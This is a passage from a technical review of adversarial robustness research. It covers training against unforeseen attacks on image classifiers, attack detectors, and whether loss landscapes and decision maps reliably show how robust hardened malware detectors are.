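New attacks can appear after a model is deployed, and the developer can respond by training on each one. Dai and colleagues simulated this with their CIFAR-10 model. They began with the Euclidean attack, then introduced StAdv, the pixel-bounded attack and ReColor, with ten epochs of extra training for each. The table shows the simplest version of this procedure, in which the extra training used only the newest attack. Figures are percentages, and bold marks the attack the model had just trained on.

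| Stage | Euclidean | StAdv | Pixel-bounded | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **69.70** | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 45.45 | **54.50** | 6.09 | 41.98 | 5.87 |
| 3 | 70.53 | 11.17 | **41.63** | 63.46 | 7.74 |
| 4 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | **69.03** | 2.49 |

Each round fixes the latest weakness, but by the end the model has lost nearly all its resistance to StAdv, and its union accuracy is hardly better than at the start. A later update can undo the protection gained by training on an attack, so that attack has to stay in the test suite.

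Dai and colleagues' remedy is to penalise how far an attack can move the model's class scores. Write $h(x)$ for the list of scores, and $\Delta_1(x)$ and $\Delta_2(x)$ for the greatest Euclidean distances that two attacks can move it. Under some assumptions about the loss, they prove that, with high probability,

$$L_1-L_2\;\le\;M\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\Delta_1(x_i)+\Delta_2(x_i)\big)+D,$$

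where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the average losses under the two attacks, $M$ is a constant that depends on the loss function, and $D$ shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows. A small right-hand side would guarantee that a model does nearly as well under one attack as under the other. However, the developer can only measure and reduce the term for the attack that is already known. The other stays unknown until the new attack arrives, so the bound gives a reason to try the penalty and no guarantee that it works.

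The penalty worked quite well in the first stage. A model trained only on the Euclidean attack had 48.23% accuracy against StAdv with the penalty and 2.08% without it, and the penalty raised its union accuracy over the four attacks from 1.24% to 31.27%. The advantage was less clear by the last stage. The best penalised variant, which also rehearsed old attacks, reached a union accuracy of 34.92%. Rehearsing whichever known attack was worst for each image, without any penalty, reached 36.02% in about the same total training time. The penalty seems most useful before the developer has seen the new attack, which is the case that matters for held-out robustness.

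Dai and colleagues repeated the extra training for all 144 pairings of twelve first attacks with twelve new ones, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, to see whether such results depend on the choice of attacks. In their grid of results, green marks a gain in union accuracy of at least one point and red marks a loss. Most of the grid is green with the penalty, but much of it turned red when they added random noise instead of an optimised attack, although noise had helped in the first stage of training.

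A wider test on CIFAR-10 gave less encouraging results. Dai and colleagues tested models trained on one attack, with several versions of the penalty, against all twelve attacks. The best union accuracy was 8.36%, below the 10% that guessing among ten classes would give.

### Detectors trained on one attack

Cross-attack matrices look much more encouraging for detectors of attacked images. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one detector on each of eight attacks and tests each detector on all eight. The detectors build on CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. They decide whether a photograph of a face has been tampered with, rather than classifying it correctly despite the tampering. Most of the 64 accuracies are above 98%.

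The lowest accuracy is 94.47%, for a detector trained on FGSM and tested on TIPIM, an attack designed to hide people's identities from face recognition. The same detector scored 99.95% on its own attack. Accuracy overstates performance here because it favours whichever class is more common in the test set. Macro-F1, which weights clean and attacked images equally, was 84.39% for the same pair. Which attack the detector handled worst also depended on how much the attack changed the image. At the other size of change that Zhang and colleagues tested, this detector reached 99.67% on TIPIM, and its lowest accuracy was 98.21%, on an FGSM variant called TIFGSM.

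All eight attacks use the gradient, and most are derived directly from FGSM, so a detector trained on one may well recognise similar ones. These results support the claim that the detectors generalise to new attacks of a similar kind. They don't show that the detectors would detect an attack that rotates the image, or one designed to evade both the detector and the face recogniser.

### An attack that the tester already has

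The same distinction applies to public leaderboards. *RobustBench* (2020) ranks submitted models with AutoAttack but keeps the limits used in their training, so it tests new searches of the same feasible set. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, cover nine kinds of attack, including warps and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. Their main score, like UAR, divides a model's accuracy by that of a model trained for the same attack, and they report both the average and the worst result. A second score measures how sharply accuracy changes as an attack becomes slightly stronger or weaker than the one used in training, which quantifies the kind of bend that Risse and colleagues saw in their curves. The first 16 models showed progress on average, but every one did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

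All these tests are limited to attacks the tester already has. So although a bad result is conclusive, a good one may be overturned by an attack that wasn't tested, as GRAMS showed for rFGSM training of malware detectors.

An attack also stops being held out when developers use results on it to choose a model's settings, even if they never train on it. Dai and colleagues' penalty has an adjustable strength. Accuracy against StAdv was 48.23% in the experiment reported above and 17.44% in another experiment with half the penalty strength. A developer who compared these figures and kept the better setting would have used StAdv to build the model.

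The usual reply is to hold out whole families of attack, because similar attacks yield similar results, and to keep adding new ones. In OpenAI's summary of the original work, Kang and colleagues note that pixel-bounded and Euclidean tests give nearly the same information, so testing a model on one kind of attack after it was trained against the other proves little. The later version of ImageNet-UA also separates tuning from final testing. It reserves its eight core attacks for the final test and provides the other eleven for adjusting a defence.

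This makes the test harder to pass by accident, but someone still has to decide what counts as a family, and only families that people have thought of can be held out. Results are also hard to compare over time as suites grow. Fog was one of the six original attacks but is not among the eight core ones, and the scoring changed too, so similar models can have an mUAR of 50 and a UA2 of 14.

A deeper problem with treating known attacks as a sample of future ones is that attackers can choose their attacks deliberately. Kang and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as the expected accuracy when an adversary is drawn at random from some distribution. If attacks did arise that way, results on enough known families would fairly estimate accuracy on the next one. But if the test suite is public, someone trying to get malware past a detector has every reason to look for an attack outside it.

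## Whether a two-dimensional picture represents the model faithfully

An evasion rate may leave out an attack, but it counts files the detector has actually classified. Landscapes and decision maps add another source of error because they reduce a very large space to two dimensions. Each malware detector has 22,761 inputs and three hidden layers of 300 units, or about seven million weights, and a landscape shows two directions in the space of those weights. A decision map shows 2,500 points in a space of 22,761 features. Both pictures depend on settings that readers rarely see, some of which can reverse the conclusion.

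### How far each weight moves

A landscape plot must scale its random directions to the weights, because networks with differently sized weights can be the same classifier. Li and colleagues scale them filter by filter, while the algorithm printed in Huang and colleagues' paper scales them layer by layer. Both schemes move a layer by the same total distance but divide it differently among the layer's filters. The total is the same because the squared lengths of the filters add up to the squared length of the layer.

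Suppose a layer has two filters with equally many weights, one of length 5 and one of length 0.5. At $\alpha=1$, filter normalisation moves each by its own length. Layer normalisation moves both by roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{5^2+0.5^2}{2}}\approx 3.55,$$

which is 71% of the long filter's length but seven times the short one's. A unit that training had almost switched off can then have a large effect on the plotted loss.

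Li and colleagues found that the choice of normalisation can matter, since one of their nine-layer CIFAR-10 networks looked flatter than another under layer normalisation but had a higher test error. Stutz and colleagues compared layer and filter normalisation on hardened networks and saw little difference, except that filter normalisation made the networks look somewhat flatter. They attribute this to shorter steps (an average length of 21.49, against 33.13 for layer normalisation). The steps should be equally long according to the formulas, so some other detail of their implementation probably explains the gap. The scaling in the malware study may therefore have done little harm, but that depends on how unequal the units' weights were, which Huang and colleagues do not report.

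Even filter normalisation leaves an artefact in networks without batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs. Multiplying the weights and bias entering one rectified linear unit by 10 and dividing the weights leaving it by 10 doesn't change the network's outputs. The noise a plot adds to the outgoing weights depends on the length of their filters, which may hardly have changed. That noise now multiplies a signal ten times as strong, so the same classifier looks sharper.

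Batch normalisation can also distort the plot. Gabdullin (2024), in *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes*, plotted several well-known image networks with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ running from −20 to 20. In many of them the loss grew so large that the plot showed no useful structure. Filter normalisation didn't prevent this, though a variant of it sometimes helped. ResNet-18's plot was featureless when its batch normalisation used stored statistics, as it does in deployment, but showed an ordinary basin when it recalculated them for each batch. Gabdullin concedes that the very wide range may be partly responsible, and calls the choice of range somewhat arbitrary.

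The range also matters for the malware plots. Stutz and colleagues plotted random directions out to half the size of the weights, using 51 points. Huang and colleagues' plots have 17 grid points along each axis, and only five of those lie that close to the trained weights. A pit around the trained weights could be too narrow to contain any grid point except the centre.

### Which directions the plot follows

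The cosine of the angle between two random directions in $n$ dimensions has an expected absolute value of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.0003 for seven million weights. If the loss rises steeply along one direction, a random direction will have almost no component along that direction.

Li and colleagues explain that the curvature in a random slice, meaning how quickly its slope changes, is a weighted average of the curvatures of the whole surface. If the loss has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and none in 999 others, a random direction has an average curvature of 1. The plot would look flat even though a small move in the curved direction would sharply increase the loss.

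This averaging makes some features of a plot more reliable than others. If a slice bends downwards anywhere, the full surface does too, but the surface can also bend downwards elsewhere when the slice looks like a smooth bowl. The small bump in the BCA model's own-attack plot, if it is there, is therefore a real property of the loss on those files. The smooth plots of the other three hardened models are weaker evidence, since there might be bumps in other directions.

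Li and colleagues looked for curvature not visible in their plots by computing the most negative and most positive curvature at each plotted point. In smooth-looking regions, the negative curvatures were tiny relative to the positive ones, less than 1% of their size for one network. This suggests that hidden bumps are unlikely in those regions, but the loss could still rise very fast in a direction the plots don't show.

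Huang and colleagues also sampled new directions for each picture. The BCA model's surface becomes more chaotic in the pooled-attack plot, probably because of the added files, but the change of directions could also have contributed. Reusing the same two directions would have ruled this out without extra work.

Wu, Xia and Wang tested how much the choice of random direction matters for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They repeated their one-dimensional plots along ten random directions and got very similar shapes. Two-dimensional plots at epochs 100, 140 and 200 agreed with the one-dimensional ones, but each took about four days on one graphics card, compared with two hours for a one-dimensional plot. These results make it less likely that Huang and colleagues' large contrasts came from an unlucky choice of directions, though a malware detector with binary inputs could behave differently.

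Agreement between random directions only shows that the plot is repeatable. Gabdullin points out that after training, the loss behaves very differently in only a few directions, so random plots resemble each other and it is hard to get a new perspective by drawing another. Ten random plots can all miss the same sharp direction. Finding it requires a deliberate search, for example along the eigenvectors of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) that point in the directions of greatest curvature.

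### Attacked inputs that no longer fit the weights

For a hardened model, the plotted loss should be the loss under attack, so somebody has to decide which attacked inputs to use. The cheap method is to generate them once against the trained weights $\theta^*$ and use the same set everywhere in the plot. After a move $v$, however, the model is a different classifier with different weaknesses. The old attacked input $A_{\theta^*}(x)$ is still in the feasible set, so

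$$L(\theta^*+v,\,A_{\theta^*}(x),\,y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta^*+v,\,x',\,y),$$

and the plotted loss can only be too low.

A linear classifier with two weights shows how reusing an old attacked input after the weights change can flatten a loss plot. Suppose the weights are $(1,\,0.2)$, the input is $(1,\,1)$, a positive score is correct, and the attacker can change each value by up to 0.5. The best attack lowers both values to 0.5, for a score of 0.6. If the second weight changes to −0.2, the old attacked input scores 0.4, but a new attack would instead raise the second value to 1.5 and bring the score down to 0.2. The logistic loss rises by 0.08 with the old input and by 0.16 with the new one, so reusing the old input misses about half of the rise.

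Wu, Xia and Wang regenerated the attacked images with PGD for every altered network. They argued that two earlier studies had failed to connect flatness with robustness because they used a fixed set of attacked images. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries* (Prabhu, Yap and colleagues, 2019) found that adversarially trained networks had sharper landscapes than ordinarily trained ones, while Yu and colleagues saw no obvious difference. Yu and colleagues apparently plotted the loss on unaltered images instead, but the objection still applies, since an unaltered image also belongs to the feasible set and gives another underestimate.

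For the malware plots, Huang and colleagues' algorithm computes the loss on the same attacked files at all 289 grid points. It does not recompute the attacks for the altered weights at each point, so the flat surfaces of the rFGSM, BGA and dFGSM models may be partly an artefact of attacks poorly matched to those weights.

The pooled-attack plots underestimate the loss even at the centre, because many of their files come from attacks on other detectors. The dFGSM attack gets 39.6% of test files past the BGA model when it targets that model directly, yet the model's pooled landscape looks flat and smooth, possibly because of these mismatched files.

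Computing time is a poor excuse for a fixed set in this case. Regenerating 250 attacked files at every grid point takes

$$250\times289\times50\approx3.6\text{ million}$$

gradient computations. A single training pass attacks 11,400 malicious files with 50 steps each, or 570,000 computations, so an own-attack plot with fresh files would cost about as much as six of the detector's 150 training passes.

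### Average-case and worst-case flatness

Stutz and colleagues compared how flat hardened models look with how flat they are. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against seven-step PGD, regenerated the attacked images for every altered network, and averaged the plots over ten random directions. The plots were misleading even with these precautions. Training with smaller batches, or with the Adam optimiser, lowered the test error under AutoAttack from 62.8% to about 58%, but the landscapes looked less flat than the baseline's.

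With AWP, which trains the model against harmful weight changes, the loss landscape looked flat in random directions but very sharp in directions chosen to raise the loss. Stutz and colleagues add that nobody can tell from a plot how much flatness is enough.

They therefore measured flatness with two numbers. Let $\rho(\theta)$ be the average loss on test images under attack, and let $\nu$ be a change to the weights that is no larger than a fraction $\xi$ of the weights in each layer. Then

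$$\text{average-case: }\;\mathbb{E}_\nu[\rho(\theta+\nu)]-\rho(\theta),\qquad \text{worst-case: }\;\max_\nu\rho(\theta+\nu)-\rho(\theta).$$

Both measures are increases in loss, so lower values mean flatter models. The average-case measure uses $\xi=0.5$ and is averaged over ten random weight changes. The worst-case measure uses $\xi$ well below 1% because the loss rises quickly in harmful directions. It involves searching for the weight change and the attacked images together.

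The table shows some of their results for methods that all build on plain adversarial training. SiLU replaces the rectified linear unit with a smoother function, Entropy-SGD is an optimiser that searches for wide valleys in the loss surface, weight clipping caps the size of every weight, and AutoAugment applies strong distortions to the training images.

| Training method | Test error under AutoAttack (%) | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise |
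|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| SiLU | 60.0 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Weight clipping | 56.5 | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| AWP | 54.3 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment | 54.0 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

AWP's worst-case rise is less than half the baseline's, although its plot looks sharp. The plot and the measurement probably disagree because the plot follows harmful directions out to 2.5% of the weights' size, at least eight times the distance that $\xi$ allows in the measurement. AWP could therefore be flat very close to the trained weights and steep further out. AutoAugment has a smaller worst-case rise than AWP, even though AWP seeks flatness and AutoAugment doesn't.

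Across all the models, the loss under attack had a correlation of 0.85 with the average-case rise but only 0.54 with the worst-case rise, partly because the worst-case measure depends heavily on $\xi$ and varies between training runs. When Stutz and colleagues retrained their baseline, its worst-case rise fell from 6.49 to 5.1.

They also measured average-case flatness using the loss on unaltered images. Its correlation with the loss under attack was just 0.27, which supports Wu, Xia and Wang's view that a loss landscape can indicate robustness only if it is computed on properly attacked inputs.

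The correlation of 0.85 is strong but has many exceptions. Entropy-SGD gave the smallest average-case rise in the table, but its error rate was nearly ten percentage points higher than that of training with extra unlabelled images. SiLU had a larger average-case rise than the baseline but made fewer errors. The correlation also concerns the loss, which can fall without reducing errors. With ten classes, a model that gives every class the same probability has a loss of $\ln 10\approx2.3$. Above that level, most of the improvement comes from making wrong answers less confident. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards less extreme probabilities, almost halved the average-case rise to 0.65 but reduced errors only from 62.8% to 61.2%.

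A numerical measure of sharpness can mislead as badly as a picture if it isn't adjusted for the scale of the weights. Some researchers judge sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Stutz and colleagues found an eigenvalue of 1,990 for their baseline, then doubled the weights of its convolutional layers, a change that batch normalisation cancels out. The eigenvalue dropped to 505, while halving the weights instead raised it to 7,936. Doubling the weights should divide curvature by four, so rescaling alone roughly accounts for these figures, and the test error stayed at 62.8% throughout. Their own measures hardly changed, with worst-case rises between 6.48 and 6.50.

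### Sharper because of a harder task

Prabhu and colleagues' finding still holds when a new attack is searched for at every altered set of weights, as Wu, Xia and Wang recommend. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (Yamada, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) used this method and found that landscapes became sharper as the limit $\varepsilon$ used in training increased from zero.

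They also tried to prove that this must happen in logistic regression, where the score is a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ and the label $y$ is 1 or −1. An attacker who can move the input by a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon$ does most damage by moving it directly against the weights, which makes the loss

$$\log\big(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|)\big).$$

Differentiating twice with respect to the weights, Yamada and colleagues find that at the minimum the curvature in every direction perpendicular to $w$ is

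$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\|w\|}.$$

Doubling $\varepsilon$ therefore doubles the curvature if the weights stay the same size.

The proof covers less than the title suggests, because it assumes that the gradient is zero for every training example separately. For finite weights, this requires

$$y\,x=\varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

for every example. All the examples in a class would then be the same point, exactly $\varepsilon$ from the decision boundary. No real dataset looks like this, so the experiments carry most of the weight. On MNIST images of zeros and ones, the three largest curvatures grew almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$, whereas training on random noise of the same size sharpened the landscape much less. ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same trend. As the pixel limit rose from 0 to 16/255, the gap between training and test accuracy, with each model attacked at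 its own limit, grew from 5.1 to 22.0 percentage points.

These results fit with Wu, Xia and Wang's once we account for the size of the changes each model was hardened against. Among models hardened against the same changes, those with flatter landscapes tend to have smaller gaps. But hardening against larger changes makes the landscape sharper, so a flat landscape may only mean that the model was hardened against smaller changes.

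If this carries over to malware, it could help explain why Huang and colleagues call the BCA model "flat but not robust" in one of their two descriptions of it. BCA changes its files so little that they are easy to resist, which would leave the BCA model with a flat landscape under that attack.

### What a decision map leaves out

Decision maps involve no random weight changes, but they have other distortions. In Huang and colleagues' maps, each unit's vector blends several files, so many of its values are fractions. The detector accepts fractions, but a real program either imports a function or doesn't. Training used only zeros and ones, so it never directly tested how the detector handles values between them.

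The colour of a unit can therefore be wrong for every file on it. Suppose a detector with two features computes the score $|x_1-x_2|-0.5$ and calls a file malicious if the result is positive. It classifies both $[1,0]$ and $[0,1]$ as malicious, with a score of 0.5. If both files are placed on a unit halfway between them, that unit has the vector $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and a score of −0.5, so the map colours it benign. The map would then show two malicious files on a benign unit, even though the detector catches both.

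In the real feature space, this blending can move a file about as far as an attack does. A unit halfway between two files that differ in 100 imports is a Euclidean distance of 5 from each, while BCA moves a file by at most about 7. If a malicious file and its attacked version land on the same unit, they get the same colour, so the map cannot show that the classifier detected one and missed the other.

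Distance to the boundary on the map has no fixed meaning either. Adjacent units might differ by two imports in one area and 200 in another. The map also doesn't account for the rule that an attacker can only add imports, so an attacker may be unable to move a malicious file into a benign region beside it. For example, a detector might classify $[1,0,0]$ as benign and $[1,1,0]$ as malicious. These files differ by one import and might be neighbours on a map, but an attacker starting from $[1,1,0]$ cannot reach $[1,0,0]$.

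These problems make the counts of attacked files near the boundary on the own-attack maps less reliable. Each map has its own grid, and grids trained on different files can differ in arrangement and in the length of the boundary, which changes how many units lie beside it. Marks for files on the same unit may also cover each other, so the seven or so marks on the dFGSM model's map could represent more than seven files.

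The pooled-attack maps are easier to compare because they share one grid. But the blending remains, and some attacked files still came from attacks on other detectors.

How to construct reliable maps of this kind is a research question in its own right, and Paiton and colleagues cite work on it by Rodrigues, Espadoto, Hirata and Telea, *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps* (2019). The most basic measure of a map's fidelity is how often its colours match the detector's own answers. For $n$ files, let $f(x_i)$ be the detector's answer for a file and $f(w_{u(i)})$ its answer for the vector of the unit where that file lands. The agreement is

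$$F=\frac{\text{number of files with }f(x_i)=f(w_{u(i)})}{n}.$$

Huang and colleagues do not report how often a unit's colour matches the detector's answer for the files that land on it, and the rate could be low for the BCA model. That detector misses 7.9% of test files under its own attack, and probably a similar share of training files. At that rate, if half of the attacked files on its map landed on units coloured benign, the colour would contradict the detector's answer for at least 42% of the attacked files. Relying on the map's warning about this model would first require evidence that the colours of blended vectors predict anything about real files.

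### Checks that a careful user can run

Anyone drawing a landscape can test how the directions are scaled by also plotting an equivalent copy of the network, with one layer's weights and biases scaled up and the next layer's weights scaled down to compensate. If the two plots differ even though their directions use the same random numbers, the scaling method is at fault. Stutz and colleagues ran a similar test, and their plots for the rescaled networks matched the original.

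Ten one-dimensional plots are more informative than one surface. With Huang and colleagues' range and spacing, ten lines require 170 points, fewer than the 289 in a single grid, and they show how much the result varies with direction. Finer spacing near the centre would be worth the extra time. All the models should share the same random numbers before scaling, and the attack should be rerun on the files for each altered network. A user can also add a line that follows a harmful direction, found by gradient ascent on the loss. This line can be plotted at several ranges, because AWP looked so different close up and further out.

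A decision map should colour each mark by the detector's output for the file itself, and the background by its output for the units. Marks that differ in colour from their background show where the map is unreliable. Replacing each unit's vector with that of the nearest real file would ensure that the background colours also come from valid inputs. Rounding the vector is less satisfactory because it drops every import that is uncommon among the files near that unit. A user should report the agreement $F$ separately for benign, malicious and attacked files, since a good overall figure can hide a poor one for attacked files. The user should also retrain the map from several random starting points to see whether the counts near the boundary change.

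A histogram of the detector's outputs on the attacked files is a useful comparison because it shows how many files the detector catches and how confidently, without a map's distortion. If a decision map seems to show a weakness that the histogram does not, the user should check whether the weakness comes from the files or from the blended vectors.

Both kinds of picture also need a test of how people read them. Huang and colleagues already knew the detectors' ranking when they interpreted their plots, which made it easy to see the expected order in a handful of marks or a slightly rougher surface. A fairer test would give unlabelled pictures to someone who has not seen the evasion rates. It should include two training runs of each model, because pictures that vary as much between runs as between training methods can't be used to rank the methods. It would also need more detectors than the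 malware study had, so that a reader is unlikely to guess the right order.

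## Whether a picture says anything about an attack it does not contain

A landscape averages the loss over a chosen set of files, and a decision map marks the files placed on it. Even a perfectly faithful picture would cover only those files. To learn about a held-out attack from either picture, a developer needs a reason to expect the model to treat that attack's files like the ones it shows.

Robustness can fail to carry over in several ways, and it helps to keep them apart. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, an earlier paper than the two already discussed, compare the feasible set $S$ that a developer trained against with a larger set $T$ that the real attacker uses. Let $\hat L_S$ be the average worst-case loss over $S$ on the training data, and let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the expected worst-case losses over each set on new data. They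 split the gap between $L_T$ and $\hat L_S$ into one part for the larger set and one for new data. The training attack $A$ can miss the true maximum, so writing $\hat L_A$ for the training loss that it finds adds a third part:

$$L_T-\hat L_A=\underbrace{(L_T-L_S)}_{\text{larger feasible set}}+\underbrace{(L_S-\hat L_S)}_{\text{new data}}+\underbrace{(\hat L_S-\hat L_A)}_{\text{missed by the search}}.$$

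A picture can be informative about one of these parts and useless for the others.

The flatness correlations reported in 2020 and 2021 mostly concern whether robustness carries over to new images. Wu, Xia and Wang related flatness to the gap between training and test images under the same PGD attack, and Stutz and colleagues describe poor robust generalisation as robustness that does not carry over to new examples. Stutz and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.87 between flatness and the loss under attack, with a p-value below $10^{-21}$. Flatness measured on training images also predicted robustness on test images. But the attacker's pixel limit was the same in training and testing, so the correlation is not evidence about larger feasible sets.

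Flatness does not in general guarantee good performance even on new data. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) study smooth convex problems, where ordinary gradient descent generalises optimally. They use a very strict definition of flatness, which requires the training loss to be exactly zero everywhere within a fixed distance of the solution. They construct a problem with a flat solution that does badly on new data and a sharp one that does as well as possible. Sharpness-aware gradient descent, which takes each step on the worst loss near the current weights, can also end up at a flat solution that generalises poorly. These are worst cases built for a proof, so they do not refute the correlations in trained networks, but they are a reason to check those correlations again in a new setting, such as malware detection.

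### A smooth landscape and a 99.2% evasion rate

The two malware papers together contain a case where the picture looked reassuring but an attack missing from it defeated the model, though neither paper makes this comparison. Huang and colleagues describe the dFGSM model's landscape as flat and smooth in both the own-attack and the pooled-attack plot. The pooled-attack plot includes files from the four in-house attacks but none from Grosse's. In Al-Dujaili and colleagues' evasion table, Grosse's attack gets 99.2% of malicious test files past this model and 99.7% past the undefended model, so the hardening stopped only about 19 more files out of 3,800.

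| Model | Pooled-attack landscape | Highest evasion among the four pictured attacks (%) | Evasion under Grosse's attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | flat, smooth | 7.0 | 35.0 |
| BGA | flat, smooth | 39.6 | 68.4 |
| dFGSM | flat, smooth | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| BCA | chaotic | 99.5 | 98.6 |
| Undefended | chaotic | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The landscapes separate the models well on the attacks they include. But under Grosse's attack, which they don't include, evasion rates for the three models with smooth landscapes range from 35.0% to 99.2%, and the worst of the three does slightly worse than the BCA model, whose landscape is chaotic.

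New data cannot explain this failure, because the dFGSM model misses only 6.4% of unaltered test files and the same share under its own attack. Grosse's attack does not use a larger feasible set either. It obeys the add-only rule, so every file it produces was also allowed for dFGSM. The failure therefore comes from the last term of the formula. The model's worst-case evasion rate was already at least 99.2%, and the 6.4% counted only the evasions that dFGSM could find.

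Grosse's attack raises the model's benign output. In a detector with two classes whose probabilities add up to 1, a higher benign probability always means a higher loss on a malicious file. The attack therefore finds files with high loss under the same loss function that the landscape shows, but the plot left those files out.

One model and one attack are enough to refute the claim that a smooth pooled-attack landscape guarantees robustness to other attacks. Smoothness may still be useful as a rough guide, since the rFGSM model also has a smooth landscape and has the lowest evasion rate of the five models under Grosse's attack.

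### Why a bad picture counts for more than a good one

If a malicious file in a picture has a high loss at the trained weights, the detector gets that file wrong, but low losses for every file in the picture don't rule out high losses for files outside it. The pooled-attack landscape uses 1,000 attacked files, while a single program with 100 imports has $2^{22{,}661}$ allowed versions.

A random sample would allow a stronger conclusion, but it could not rule out a successful attack, because an attacker needs only one version of a program that the detector misses. Suppose the detector catches all of 1,000 versions drawn at random. With 95% confidence, it misses fewer than about 0.3% of all versions. There are $2^{22{,}661}$ versions, so that bound still allows more than $2^{22{,}652}$ misses.

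Some bad-looking pictures are false alarms, because roughness away from the centre of a landscape belongs to networks that nobody has deployed, and the colours of a decision map come from blended vectors, which may not correspond to real files. Confirming a weakness requires running the suspicious file through the detector, which is an ordinary test. Pictures can help people choose which files to test, but whether they can also support conclusions about untested files is disputed.

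### How much the malware results could owe to chance

Huang and colleagues' pictures broadly agree with the published ranking, which might mean that they capture something beyond the files used to draw them. With only five models, however, broad agreement is easy to get. There are

$$\binom{5}{2}=10$$

ways to choose two models out of five, so a picture with no relation to robustness would still pick out the two poor models one time in ten. This is what the pooled-attack landscapes achieved. A perfect ranking of all five would be much stronger evidence, because it happens by chance only once in $5!=120$ tries, but the landscapes did not provide one. The own-attack maps put the four hardened models in the published order, which has a chance of one in 24.

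Even the one-in-ten figure overstates the evidence for the landscapes. The undefended model had no hardening, so its failure was predictable without a picture. That left only the task of picking the BCA model out of the four hardened ones, which a random guess would do one time in four.

Huang and colleagues also drew four sets of pictures, with own-attack and pooled-attack versions of both the landscapes and the maps. If each set had an independent one-in-ten chance of separating the two groups, the probability that at least one would do so is $1-0.9^4\approx0.34$. The sets show the same models and are not independent, so the true probability is probably lower. But a reader can look for bumps, general roughness, marks near the boundary or large benign regions, and each additional feature raises the chance that one of them separates the groups by coincidence.

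These odds assume that the reader commits to an answer before seeing the ranking, but Huang and colleagues already knew the ranking. If the ranking includes Grosse's attack, the dFGSM model arguably belongs with the poor models, so the landscapes put it in the wrong group.

### When robustness to known changes limits the damage from new ones

Dai and colleagues make the best positive case for robustness that extends to unknown changes. They divide a classifier into a feature extractor $h$, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a top-level classifier $g$, which turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of $h$ over a feasible set $N$ is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an input, averaged over inputs:

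$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

The argument assumes that the output of $g$ changes by at most $\sigma$ per unit of change in the features, and the loss by at most $\rho$ per unit of change in the output. Take the version of an input in $T$ with the highest loss. The distance between its features and those of the unaltered input is at most the largest distance within $T$, so its loss is higher by at most $\rho\sigma$ times that distance. The unaltered input also belongs to $S$, so its own loss cannot exceed the worst loss over $S$. Averaging over inputs gives

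$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

If $h$ produces the class scores and $g$ passes them unchanged, then $\sigma=1$. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $\rho=\sqrt2$. A variation of 0.5 would therefore limit the average rise in loss to about 0.71, whichever method the attacker uses to search $T$.

A developer who does not know $T$ cannot measure $V(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function $s$ that equals zero at zero, increases from there, and satisfies $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor training could produce. The bound then becomes $\rho\sigma\,s(V(h,S))$, which the developer can lower by reducing the variation over the known set.

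The argument depends on whether such a function exists. If the developer trains without attacks, $S$ contains only the unaltered input, so the variation over $S$ is always zero and places no limit on the variation over $T$. If the features are linear and $T$ allows changes exactly twice as large as $S$ does, the variation doubles, so $s(v)=2v$. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function also exists when the attacker gains a second kind of norm ball, such as a Euclidean ball in addition to a pixel-bounded one, provided that the features are linear and their strongest response to a change is at most a fixed multiple of their weakest.

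For neural networks, the only evidence is measurements. The variation over the known and larger sets was computed for 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks per training attack, and in each of four cases a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. Drawing these lines required running the larger attack, so the plots do not guarantee that the same lines would hold for another network or a different kind of change.

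Still, penalising variation during training helped a good deal. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last two columns, the attacker can use both the training attack and additional attacks. The additional attacks in the last column are StAdv, ReColor, and larger pixel-bounded and Euclidean changes.

| Training attack | Penalty | Unaltered (%) | Training attack (%) | Plus StAdv (%) | Plus all four (%) |
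|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | no | 88.49 | 66.65 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Euclidean | yes | 85.21 | 67.38 | 34.40 | 11.77 |
| Pixel-bounded | no | 82.83 | 47.47 | 4.38 | 2.48 |
| Pixel-bounded | yes | 72.91 | 48.84 | 18.62 | 12.59 |

Models trained with and without the penalty have similar accuracy under the training attack but very different robustness to StAdv. The penalty also lowers ordinary accuracy, and its gains in robustness are uneven. For the model trained on pixel-bounded changes, accuracy against the larger Euclidean attack fell slightly, from 24.94% to 24.38%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may predict the loss under a new attack poorly.

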